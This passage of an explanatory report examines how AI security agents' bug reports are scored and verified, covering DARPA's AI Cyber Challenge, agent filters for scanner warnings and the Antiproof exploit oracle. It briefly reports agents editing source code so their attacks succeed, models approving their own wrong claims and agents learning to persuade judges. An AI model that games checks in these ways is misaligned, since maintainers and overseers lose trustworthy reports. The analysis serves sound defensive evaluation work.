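The rule for bundles was much harsher. A wrong link subtracted roughly as many points from the score as a right one would have added, so a bundle was worth submitting only if it was more likely right than wrong. In the final, 91 of 99 bundles were right, compared with about half of the 202 patches that counted towards accuracy. The harsher rule may have helped, but the tasks also differ, because a system that writes a patch from a crashing input has already linked the two.

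### Errors that cost nothing

A system with no correct submissions in a challenge scores zero, however many incorrect ones it sends. Eight of the challenges contained no planted flaw. A system that correctly submitted nothing on one of these scored the same as a system that submitted a hundred false claims, and the second system might find a real flaw by luck. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to protect maintainers, since most claims about a well-tested project will be false.

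Repeated reports of one crash also did not lower a team's accuracy, because the organisers scored only the last input for each flaw and left the others out of the accuracy count. After its main scheduling computer ran out of memory, team Lacrosse's system produced only inputs that triggered the same flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Their late arrival reduced the team's points for that flaw but not its accuracy. If curl's maintainers had received these as bug reports, they would have had to recognise them all as duplicates.

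Two other exemptions are easier to defend. A patch that built but failed the project's tests did not count as an error, because programmers normally revise patches after seeing test results. A reproducible crash that revealed only a fault in the harness earned no points but led to no deduction, which seems fair since the organisers supplied the harness.

DARPA also threatened to disqualify teams that exploited the scoring, for example by removing every call that frees memory to fix a double-free, or by comparing the challenge code with the public version to find planted flaws. Deducting points for wrong submissions would not prevent the second trick, because the submissions would be correct.

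### Results of the final

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 known flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Many of the flaws were not especially hard to find, since ordinary fuzzers found 34 when Zhang and colleagues ran them on the same code.

The table's final scores and overall share of correct submissions come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award presentation by Carney, the competition's manager. The other columns come from Zhang and colleagues.

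| Team | Score | All submissions right | Crashing inputs right | Patches right | Points lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 100% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 90% | 79% | 0.3% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 62% | 32% | 7.2% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 80% | 23% | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 91% | 75% | 0.3% |
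| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 100% | 33% | 10.7% |

Theori's overall accuracy is poor in both sources, at 44% in Carney's slides and about 53% when its submissions by type in Zhang and colleagues' figures are added up.

For most teams, crashing inputs were correct more often than patches, probably because a system can run an input before submitting it. The organisers tested each patch against every team's crashing inputs, so one that stopped only the system's own version of the attack would fail. The system couldn't fully check a patch beforehand because it had never seen some of those inputs.

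Theori lost 16.3 points, or 7% of its score, to the multiplier. Before that it led Trail of Bits by 227 to 220, so its errors dropped it from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million in prize money. The deduction changed its placing only because the two teams were so close. Fuzzing Brain lost 8% and would have finished fourth anyway.

### Did the deduction make teams more careful?

The best evidence of the scoring's effect is how teams set up their systems before the final. A system could submit a patch for a flaw it suspected but couldn't trigger, at the risk of an accuracy penalty. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), based on interviews with rival teams, reports that Team Atlanta switched off this ability to avoid such penalties. Theori reportedly allowed up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a crash.

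Theori's plan was reasonable under the formula. Suppose a system has earned 12 points for one confirmed flaw by submitting a crashing input, a patch and a bundle, and then adds two speculative patches. If both fail, three of its five submissions are correct, and it loses 2.6% of its score, or about 0.3 points. If one succeeds, it gains between 3 and 6 points, depending on how late it submits the patches. The pair is therefore worth submitting if the chance that one works is at least about 5 to 9%, depending on the same timing.

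Some of these gambles worked. Carney's slides list 11 patches for real flaws that nobody had planted, three of them without a crashing input. Only the systems from Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse could make patches without one, and those teams had the three lowest accuracy rates. But Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's errors to bursts on one or two challenges, probably from generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Low accuracy in this competition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system invented flaws.

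Team Atlanta seems to have worried about the multiplier more than its effect on scores warranted. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's paper on its system, describes false submissions as significantly degrading the overall score, yet one wrong submission alongside ten correct ones lowers the score by 0.007%. A deduction can discourage people from guessing simply because they dislike it, but an agent trained on the actual scores would probably learn how small the deduction is.

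Nobody ran the same systems without the multiplier, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The ranking is weak evidence of that effect, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori, for instance, scored little after the early phases, perhaps because the compiled files for Wireshark took up about a terabyte and filled their disks.

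### Judging other people's bug reports

The organisers also sent the systems 13 bug reports in the format that automatic code scanners use. Eight described real flaws and five did not, and the systems had to tell them apart, which is close to the job that curl's maintainers do.

Of the 13 reports, 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 correctly and Shellphish 9, both relying mainly on a language model's opinion. That is only slightly better than the 8 a system would have got right by calling every report valid. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain called a report valid mostly when it matched a crash they had already found, and they had no way to reject a report. Team Atlanta also wrongly matched two of the invalid reports to crashes it had found. The sample is too small to rank the methods.

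### The real flaws, and what their maintainers thought

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and reported that the systems had patched 12 of them. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for OSTIF, a non-profit that managed the reporting to maintainers, and writes that engineers from the company Ada Logics reproduced every flaw before contacting a project.

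All 27 were therefore real faults, but some were not vulnerabilities because they fell outside the project's threat model. Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, warns programmers to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so an input that only causes an exception is not a security problem there. Woeste doesn't say how many findings failed for this reason, so the confirmed rate is unknown. She suggests that future systems check the project's documentation before reporting anything.

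Two of the teams have since reported findings to maintainers, who apply their own standards. According to Woeste, Fuzzing Brain has found 62 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 (69%). Team Atlanta has found 25, of which maintainers have fixed or confirmed 17 (68%). The rates are nearly equal, although the teams' accuracy in the final differed greatly. People may have checked the findings before sending them, and some reports may still be unanswered.

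### Four scoring rules compared

Suppose an agent has ten findings it is sure of and thirty guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right. If every correct finding is worth the same, how many of the guesses should it submit?

| Rule | A guess pays if its chance of being right exceeds | Guesses submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Zero | All 30 |
| Count reduced by the accuracy multiplier | 0.07% at first, later up to about 12% | About 5 |
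| Payment when the project merges a fix | Cost of preparing the fix ÷ payment | All 30 if a fix costs less than 5% of the payment |
| Deposit lost on invalid reports | Deposit ÷ (deposit + payment) | None if the deposit is over 1/19 of the payment |

Under the accuracy multiplier, submitting five guesses would raise the agent's expected score from 10 to 10.1, while submitting all thirty would cut it to about 8.6.

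Paying only for merged fixes makes the reporter do more of the work, but a reporter can use a language model to write a patch with little effort. Maintainers still have to review the patch because they can't rely on tests alone. Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents patch flaws from the competition, and human reviewers found that between 38 and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. One common mistake was to stop the crash without repairing its cause.

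The rule also favours small, safe changes. A maintainer might gladly merge a length check in labelserver's draw_text, even though no visitor could have exploited its absence. The rule can also deny payment for good work. Ordinary code changes removed some of the flaws from the final before Ada Logics reproduced them, so their finders would have received nothing.

A deposit discourages guessing most directly, and it can be small. At curl's old average payout of about $1,100, a $58 deposit would have made it unprofitable to submit a report with a 5% chance of earning the payout. It would have done less to stop people who believed their chatbot, at least until they lost their first deposit. It would also have kept out some honest researchers who couldn't spare the money or didn't trust the team's judgement.

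A project that keeps lost deposits gains by rejecting reports. Firedancer's charge avoids this because the researcher destroys the token, so the project gets nothing. In open-source projects, a reporter with a bad record can avoid the accuracy multiplier's penalty by opening a new account, which the seven finalists could not do.

None of these rules discourages reports of non-exploitable crashes if the judge accepts them, because an agent could submit as many as it finds, keep a perfect accuracy rate and get all its deposits back.

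### Using such a rule to train an agent

A laboratory could use any of the four rules as a training reward. The accuracy multiplier would be a poor choice on its own. On code without flaws, an agent would earn zero whether it submitted false claims or nothing at all, so it would have no reason to stay silent. Occasional rewards for lucky guesses would then train it to guess.

A fixed deduction for each false claim discourages the agent from reporting bugs that are unlikely to be real. If a right claim earns one point and a false claim loses d points, reporting raises the agent's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds d/(1 + d). That chance must be above 50% when d is 1, and above 80% when d is 4. Too large a deduction could teach the agent to report nothing, especially early in training, when most of its claims are wrong.

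The final provides no evidence on how either reward would work, because most teams used unmodified commercial models and the only custom-trained model, Team Atlanta's, retrieved relevant code for its patching agents. To measure over-reporting, a laboratory could train two copies of a model, one with the deduction and one without, then run both on vulnerable programs and on the same programs after their developers fixed them. Any report of a fixed flaw in the repaired programs would be false, and results on the vulnerable versions would show how many real flaws the more cautious copy missed.

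## Language-model agents that filter scanner warnings

In DARPA's final, systems that relied on a language model to judge scanner-style bug reports did barely better than calling every report valid. Other researchers have tried the same task on thousands of warnings, using agents that can open more files before judging each one. Their filters remove most false warnings, but some also discard many real ones.

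### Why scanners warn too often

A static analyser examines source code without running it. CodeQL, a widely used one, turns a program into a database and searches it for routes by which outside data could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. It can't follow every route exactly, because even a function with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has over a million possible paths. Analysers therefore merge paths so that they can finish, which produces some false warnings.

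Analysers miss checks made elsewhere in the code. An analyser that looked only at labelserver's draw_text would warn of an overflow, because the length check is in handle_name.

Data structures can also cause false warnings. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a Java program that stores a visitor's text in a table under one key and a fixed word under another. The program then retrieves the fixed word and uses it in a system command. CodeQL and another scanner, Semgrep, both warn that the visitor could inject a command, because they track whether outside data entered the table but not which key it was stored under.

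Running several scanners doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In a test on 1,325 safe programs, CodeQL, Semgrep and the free edition of SonarQube all wrongly flagged at least 710 of the same programs. SonarQube flagged 95% of the safe programs and 96% of the vulnerable ones, so its warnings were almost useless for telling them apart. A fourth scanner, Joern, flagged only 7% of the safe programs, but also only 8% of the vulnerable ones.

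### Three agents and three models

Those safe programs belong to the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which contain a deliberately inserted flaw. Of the 1,325 safe programs, 1,303 (98.3%) were flagged by at least one of the four scanners. Xiong and Zhang gave agents the warnings and the code, and asked them to decide whether each reported flaw was real. They switched off web browsing so that the agents couldn't look up the answers.

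The study tested three agent frameworks, which are programs that connect a model to tools. Aider answers in a single round, much like an ordinary prompt. OpenHands gives the model an editor and a terminal, and SWE-agent lets it move around a repository and run commands. Each framework ran with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5. For comparison, each model also judged the warnings from a plain prompt containing the flagged file. The table shows the share of safe programs that still counted as vulnerable after filtering.

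| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

Every combination removed at least three quarters of the false warnings, and SWE-agent with Claude left about 83 safe programs flagged. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 programs that Claude had misjudged with the plain prompt but judged correctly with SWE-agent. In about half of them, the agent had read a file other than the test program. In others, it did simple arithmetic. For example, one branch of a program would put a visitor's text into a database query, but the agent worked out that the program never takes that branch because its condition compares 232 with 200.

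The tools made DeepSeek slightly worse. With SWE-agent, it overturned 145 of its own correct verdicts, each time calling a safe program vulnerable. It had often stopped checking the warning and looked for other faults instead, such as error messages that reveal too much or cookies without protective settings. Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that some of these may be real weaknesses, but the benchmark counts only the flaw named in the warning.

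SWE-agent with Claude cost about 15 cents per program. DeepSeek with Aider cost about 0.3 cents per program, roughly an eighth of the price of DeepSeek with SWE-agent, and the two performed almost identically.

### Real flaws that the filters discarded

Xiong and Zhang then ran their best combination, SWE-agent with Claude, on the vulnerable programs. It finished 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314 (22%). It dismissed 1% of the SQL injection flaws, where an attacker's text changes a database query, and 2% of the command injection flaws, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws.

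An agent can resolve an injection warning by tracing data through the code. To resolve a warning about weak hashing, it must also know which algorithms are weak and whether the weakness matters in that program. Xiong and Zhang think the agent may have dismissed such warnings as advice on good practice. In real software, that would sometimes be right, since a weak hash is harmless if a program uses it only to find duplicate files. The benchmark has no threat model for deciding whether the weakness matters.

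Results on real projects varied much more. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on versions of open-source Java projects with known vulnerabilities and sampled 50 of its 3,426 warnings. They judged 31 to be false and 19 to be real. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. The totals vary, probably because some runs didn't finish.

| Combination | False warnings removed | Real warnings discarded |
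|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 25 of 28 | 9 of 19 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

According to the paper's abstract, agents identified up to 93.3% of the false warnings. That figure comes from the last row, where GPT-5 dismissed 40 of 48 warnings, including two thirds of the real ones. A filter that dismissed every warning would score 100% on this measure. The sample is small and one researcher labelled nearly all of it, so differences of two or three warnings mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to explain that way.

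A third test used 50 CodeQL warnings from five C and C++ projects. Developers had fixed the flaws in this code months after Claude Sonnet 4's training ended. SWE-agent with Claude dismissed 21 of the 22 false warnings and 1 of the 28 accurate ones. Claude caught only 8 of the false warnings with a plain prompt, and also caught 8 when Xiong and Zhang gave it every file the agent had opened. The agent seems to have done better because it chose what to read next based on what it had just learned.

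These are the best results in the study, but at least 12 of the 22 false warnings reported only an unused variable, which would not be a vulnerability even if the warning were accurate. The test is a useful measure of how well a filter removes inaccurate warnings, but a filter would not score higher for removing the accurate but pointless findings that trouble curl's maintainers.

### Five claims about a safe function

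Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulAgent*, present a detector that states what would have to be true for a flaw to occur, then looks for evidence against it. Their main example is a function in libevent, a networking library, that builds a longer hostname by adding a suffix to a shorter one. Simplified, the important lines are:

```c
out = malloc(name_len + dot + suffix_len + 1);
if (!out) return NULL;
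memcpy(out, name, name_len);
if (dot) out[name_len] = '.';
memcpy(out + name_len + dot, suffix, suffix_len);
```

An earlier system called VulTrial, in which copies of a model play a security researcher, the code's author, a judge and a review board, claimed five flaws in this function. A reviewer rejected all five:

| Claim | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The second copy overruns the buffer | The allocation already includes the suffix length |
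| Adding the lengths overflows, so the buffer is too small | An attacker does not control the stored suffix length |
| The code uses a null pointer if allocation fails | The second line checks for this |
| A negative counter breaks the loop that finds the suffix | The counter has limits, and the loop stops at the end of the list |
| An attacker can trigger an assertion and stop the program | Normal execution never reaches the assertion |

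VulAgent's first stage raised similar concerns, but its later stages rejected them all. The procedure is easiest to follow on labelserver's draw_text:

1. **Look for suspicious code.** Several agents read the function, each watching for a different kind of problem, such as memory errors or missing permission checks. The memory agent notices that memcpy writes to a 64-byte buffer. Another agent merges reports that describe the same problem on the same lines.
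2. **Write a hypothesis.** A planning agent lists the conditions the flaw needs and the path an attack would take. Here the condition is that n can exceed 63, and the path runs from a visitor's name to memcpy. The planner must record any checks it sees along the way without using them to drop the claim.
3. **Test the conditions.** A third agent searches the surrounding code, including the function's callers, for evidence about each condition. It finds that handle_name rejects names longer than 63 bytes. The condition is false, so the agent rejects the hypothesis.
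4. **Test the path.** If the conditions had survived, a final agent would have asked whether an attacker's data can really travel along the path, and whether some check blocks every route before the dangerous operation. It keeps claims that it can't settle.

The third step works only if the agent sees all the callers. If it misses an unchecked call through a function pointer, it could reject a real flaw.

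The libevent function contains no flaw, so it can't show how often that happens. A better test, which Wang and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, uses pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. They told the model in advance what kind of flaw to look for. When asked for a direct verdict, it flagged 49% of the repaired functions. VulAgent's procedure cut this to 20%. Judging by their accuracy figures, however, the share of vulnerable functions it flagged also fell, from about 73% to 43%.

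Per 100 pairs, the procedure avoided 29 false alarms but missed 30 more real flaws. Wang and colleagues say it reduces false alarms without materially sacrificing correctness, because overall accuracy barely changed (62.0% against 61.4%). But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the avoided false alarms offset the missed flaws. The trade-off would be better in a real project, where safe functions vastly outnumber vulnerable ones, because the filter would prevent far more false alarms for each flaw it missed.

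### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a scanner produces 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real. A filter removes 90% of the false ones and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones:

- false warnings left: 950 − 855 = 95
- real warnings left: 50 − 5 = 45

The developers now have 140 warnings to read, and 32% of them are real, up from 5%. The researcher who labelled the Java warnings for Xiong and Zhang needed about 25 minutes for each. At that pace, reading the remaining 140 would take 58 hours, compared with 417 hours for all 1,000.

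Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many warnings the developers would have read without it. If they would have read them all, the filter makes them miss five real flaws. With only 58 hours available, they would have read 140 unfiltered warnings and found about seven real flaws, so using the filter finds 38 more. Most teams are probably closer to the second case. Finding the five missed flaws would mean reading the 860 discarded warnings, which would take about 72 hours per flaw.

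The loss is also hard to notice. If the developers checked 100 discarded warnings at random, they would have a better than even chance of finding no real flaws and might conclude that the filter was safe. They would do better to test the filter on known flaws, as Xiong and Zhang did, and to keep discarded warnings in a low-priority list. As a related precaution, the filter described in *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps a whole batch of warnings if the model's reply is missing or malformed.

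Anyone who judges a filter by the share of real warnings in its output can pick a bad one:

| Filter | False left | Real left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Removes 90% of false, 10% of real | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| SWE-agent with Claude, at its OWASP Benchmark rates | 61 | 39 | 39% |
| Removes 99% of false, 80% of real | About 10 | 10 | 51% |

The filter in the last row has the highest confirmed rate, but it discards 40 of the 50 real flaws. A company could use such a filter to advertise a high confirmed rate, and the maintainers who received its reports would see nothing wrong. Most would be glad to have fewer reports to read.

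Adding another filter helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. A second filter with the same error rates as the 90% filter would leave about 10 false warnings and 40 real ones if its errors were independent. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would leave the same 140 warnings as before.

### Models judging claims like their own

Many systems use the same model to make claims and check them. VulAgent used GPT-4o for both jobs, and Mythos labelled its own findings in curl "confirmed". A model that misreads the code or the threat model when making a claim may well repeat the mistake when checking the claim.

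One shared error might be a tendency to overstate urgency. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four models to assess 384 published vulnerabilities, using twelve styles of prompt. A decision tree turned each assessment into a priority, from Track (monitor it) to Act (fix it immediately). All four models set the priority too high more often than too low, and only Gemini Flash 1.5 got it right more often than it set it too high. The others were ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1, so the result covers mostly cheap models that newer ones have long since replaced.

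In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), Feng, Li and Zhang had eight models score 240 bug bounty reports with CVSS and compared the scores with those agreed between the reporter and the software's maker. The best result put 49.6% of reports at the right severity level, only ten percentage points better than rating every report Medium. Every model scored at least 45% of reports too high, whatever the prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low.

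Feng and colleagues looked for the cause of this in the models' explanations for a few cases. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned that this could lead to further attacks. The models scored it as if the attacker had already read confidential data. When a report left something out, the models tended to assume the worst. This makes low ratings hard to reach, because a model would have to conclude that no worse attack is possible, and reports rarely contain enough information to rule one out.

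Most of these models are also old, but Feng and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, on four reports. One was about a flaw that let a user change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude scored it 6.1 on the assumption that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. When Feng and colleagues reorganised the report to separate observed effects from claimed ones, the score fell to 4.2. It is not obvious which score is right, because the flaw is rated 3.5 in the US vulnerability database and the score agreed on the bounty platform was 8.1. The test shows that the problem hasn't disappeared, but four reports are too few to show how common it is in current models.

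Besides exaggerating flaws, agents sometimes dismiss real ones. SWE-agent with Claude did so for 22% of the real flaws in the OWASP Benchmark. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested eleven model configurations that checked code with the help of scanner output, and found that false assurances of safety tended to sway the models. They usually checked false alarms, which often made them less likely to call the code vulnerable. A model may therefore overstate a flaw when it reads a persuasive report, yet dismiss a real one when a tool has wrongly cleared the code.

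None of these studies asked models to judge their own claims. The most direct evidence on this is from *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. For example, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own. The effect may be smaller for code, where a model can look up a function or trace a caller, but it is unlikely to vanish.

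Using a different model for the check brings its own errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) attributes about 9% of the false alarms from such reviewers to gaps or biases in what the reviewer had learned. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. The reviewers rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones, so their severity labels were a poor guide to which findings were real.

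Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a large program whose flaws were not yet public. They let each model recheck its own findings in a new session, with a slightly different prompt. They call the recheck "beneficial but not lossless" and don't treat it as independent proof. Of the 265 confirmed problems, 14% were each found by only one model. A second model might therefore catch some errors that the first would repeat, but models that find different flaws may still make the same mistakes when checking them.

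Using such a filter as a training reward would be risky, since an agent can learn to persuade a judge, whether human or model. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite research in which superficial text was enough to get a model to approve. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report itself can bias a model that judges it, and has an agent write and run an attack where possible. Galea Curmi and Wilde likewise require a working proof of concept before they send a finding to maintainers.

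## Antiproof: accepting a finding only with an executed proof

Requiring a working proof of concept doesn't settle who decides whether the proof works. Agents at Cloudflare edited the source code to make their attacks succeed, and a language model that judges a proof may believe a misleading report. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, presented in July 2026, in which no language model makes the final decision. An agent attacks a running copy of the software, and a small program outside the agent's control checks whether the attack gained anything that an outsider shouldn't have.

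### From candidate to accepted proof

Antiproof first searches source code with static detectors, which look for patterns of known flaws. Language models write the detectors from past vulnerabilities, once for each type of flaw, and the detectors can then scan any number of projects cheaply. Shakevsky and colleagues tune them to miss as little as possible, so they also flag a lot of harmless code. Each candidate then goes through five steps:

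1. A language model merges duplicates and ranks what remains, using the project's threat model if there is one. The operator can discard low-ranked candidates or leave them until last.
2. An agent installs the real software in a container or virtual machine, with the version and settings that the candidate concerns. Another agent checks the installation, and a person reviews it.
3. In a separate copy with extra checks added, an agent tries to trigger the fault and crash the program. Shakevsky and colleagues call a successful attempt a proof of vulnerability, although the fault may still be useless to an attacker.
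4. On the unmodified copy, the oracle creates a random secret and sets a challenge that requires the claimed capability, such as reading files.
5. A separate agent, the prover, attacks that copy over the network. The oracle looks at the outcome and accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the prover can revise its attack and try again.

An accepted attack is a proof of exploitability.

### Reading a secret from labelserver

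Suppose a report claims that any visitor to labelserver can read files on the server. The test would go like this:

```
secret = 128 random bits
write secret to /challenge/secret on labelserver's machine
start labelserver
run the proof on another machine, connected only by the network
accept if the proof returns the secret
```

The secret is worthless in itself, but someone who can read that file can probably read more valuable ones.

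The report from evilginx contained an invented register value, and Stenberg had no correct value to compare it with. Antiproof's oracle has the correct value, so a chatbot that invents one has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of matching it.

The draw_text crash fails too. The prover can compile draw_text and crash it on its own machine, but that doesn't affect labelserver, and if it sends the server a 5,000-character name, handle_name rejects it. Nobody has to trace the function's callers to reject the finding. The overlong configuration line fails because a visitor can't edit the configuration file, and the leaked badge width fails because a width in pixels isn't the secret.

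The test also rejects labelserver's one real vulnerability, because the consecutive badge numbers reveal customers' names but not the secret file. To catch it, somebody would have to write another oracle, perhaps one that orders a badge with the secret printed on it and requires the prover to report the secret.

### The six oracles

Antiproof has an oracle for each of six capabilities:

| Claimed capability | What the oracle sets up | When it accepts |
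|---|---|---|
| Run code on the server | A script that writes the secret to a new file | The file contains the secret |
| Read files | A file containing the secret | The proof returns the secret |
| Write files | The prover receives the secret | The secret appears in a chosen file on the server |
| Make the server contact another machine | A listener on the network | The secret arrives from the server, not from the prover |
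| Get past a login | A gateway that gives the secret to anyone who reaches a protected page without logging in | The proof returns the secret |
| Stop the service | Nothing | The program crashes, stops responding or never finishes |

The last oracle is much weaker than the others because it has no secret and treats every outage as harm. Curl's policy excludes most crashes and endless transfers caused by a malicious server, but either could satisfy this oracle.

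The idea comes from capture-the-flag contests, where hackers prove they have broken into a machine by returning a hidden piece of text, the flag. *PACEbench* (2025), a test of how well AI agents attack software, uses a new flag each time so that an agent can't get credit for an attack it made up. For attacks on websites, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also requires the agent to have used the flaw being tested. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a maintainer would also want to hear about a different flaw.

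Weaker checks are easy to write by accident. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes one that only looked for the name of an error in the output, and any program can print that name.

### Results from 50 projects

Shakevsky and colleagues ran Antiproof on 50 widely used open-source projects with 136 million lines of code between them.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
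|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the detectors | 17,574 | |
| Proofs of vulnerability | 1,212 | 6.9% |
| Proofs of exploitability | 510 | 42% |
| Chosen for manual review | 100 | 20% |

The scan cost $2,828 in computing and model fees, or about $5.50 for each accepted attack. People's time is extra.

A scanner that counted triggered faults would have claimed 1,212 findings, more than twice as many as the oracles accepted. The difference varied widely between projects. For Tomcat, a Java web server, 34 proofs of vulnerability led to 32 accepted attacks. For the operating system FreeBSD, 180 led to only three, and for the emulator QEMU, 36 led to none. The totals don't show whether this is because most of the faults in FreeBSD and QEMU are harmless or because attacks on such software are harder for an agent to write.

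The confirmed rate is unknown because Shakevsky and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 findings survived manual review or how many the maintainers accepted. They had received 12 CVE numbers, but dividing 12 by 100 would be misleading. Some reports were probably still waiting for an answer, and some of the CVEs may not come from this scan. Antiproof's website listed five flaws in Ray, a system for distributing computing work across machines, but the scan produced only two accepted attacks on Ray.

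A CVE number doesn't show that the maintainers agree with a finding, either. The CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes three of Antiproof's findings in SGLang, a program for running language models on a server. The center published them after the maintainers didn't respond. Ray's developers clearly agreed about one of the five flaws, because they have fixed it.

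The numbered findings look serious. Of 13 on the website, ten would let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, and none merely causes a crash. But people chose which findings to review and report, so the other accepted attacks may be less serious. Shakevsky and colleagues don't break down the 510 by capability. If several hundred only stopped a service, many maintainers would care much less about them.

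### Antiproof and other detectors

To see how much Antiproof misses, Shakevsky and colleagues tested it on 66 known vulnerabilities, 20 of which attackers had already exploited. It found 64 using GPT-5.5. Given 30 minutes per target, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found about 37 using the same model, and Anthropic's Claude Code found about 39 using Opus 4.6. Semgrep found 17 and CodeQL found 6.

This is a large lead, but the score counts only whether a system reported the known flaw, so false reports don't lower it. Antiproof's detectors flagged 32,705 places in the tested code, about 500 for each known flaw, so the output would be unusable without the later steps. The comparison is good evidence that Antiproof finds most flaws of familiar types, but it doesn't show how many of its accepted findings matter.

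The lead may also be somewhat inflated. Shakevsky and colleagues built the detectors from past vulnerabilities and studied more than 400 CVE reports from the projects they evaluated. It isn't clear whether they kept the 66 test flaws out of the material used to refine the detectors.

The paper also compares the $612 cost of scanning the operating system OpenBSD with the about $20,000 Anthropic spent running Mythos on it roughly a thousand times. Antiproof is clearly cheap, but the money paid for different work in each case. Antiproof's detectors start from patterns that people have already found elsewhere, so it may miss a new kind of flaw.

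### Reviewing oracles instead of findings

Shakevsky and colleagues claim that with Antiproof, people review a small number of oracles and installations instead of every finding. Once a person has checked the file-reading oracle, it can be used to test every file-reading claim in any project. Similarly, one installation of labelserver works for every claim about the same configuration.

The possible time saving is large. Reading all 17,574 candidates would take over 7,300 hours at the 25 minutes per warning in Xiong and Zhang's study. Shakevsky and colleagues don't report how many installations they reviewed or how long it took, but their review probably took far less time.

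Their own experience suggests that individual findings still need human review, though. They selected 100 findings for manual review "due to time constraints", which left 410 accepted attacks that no one had yet prepared for disclosure. The oracle removes a great deal of sorting, but people still have to do most of the work of checking that each flaw is new and within the project's threat model, and of explaining it to the maintainers.

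Mistakes also do more damage. Wrongly approving one finding sends out one bad report, but if a reviewer overlooks that labelserver's ordinary download page can serve the secret file, every claim about reading files will pass, including claims about functions that don't exist.

The arrangement would work best if the maintainers built the installation themselves. They know which settings people use and what the software is supposed to protect, so they could accept a successful attack without much argument. Google already validates Linux kernel reports in a similar way, through a contest called kernelCTF. But a small project may not have anyone with time to build and maintain such an installation.

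### What a failed proof means

Cloudflare writes that "a suspected flaw without a working proof is speculation". This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to send to a busy engineer. But a failed proof means only that one attack didn't work, and Shakevsky and colleagues also warn against reading it as evidence that the bug is harmless.

How much we can infer from a failed proof attempt depends on the prover. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos, with occasional hints from people, exploited 21 of them to run code of its choice, while GPT-5.5 did so with two.

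Suppose one candidate in ten is exploitable. If an agent that succeeds on half of all exploitable flaws tries to exploit a candidate and fails, the chance that the candidate is exploitable drops from 10% to about 5%. If the agent succeeds on only 5% of exploitable flaws, the chance drops only to about 9.5%.

The investment firm a16z gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, 20 past cases in which attackers had manipulated prices on a cryptocurrency trading or lending system. Without internet access, the agent produced a profitable attack in only two cases, though it identified the weakness in the other 18, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. The researchers then gave it written procedures based on those same 20 cases, and it succeeded in 70% of them. The flaws were the same both times, so the improvement shows that most of the earlier failures were due to the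 agent's limitations. The 70% probably overstates how well the agent would do on new cases.

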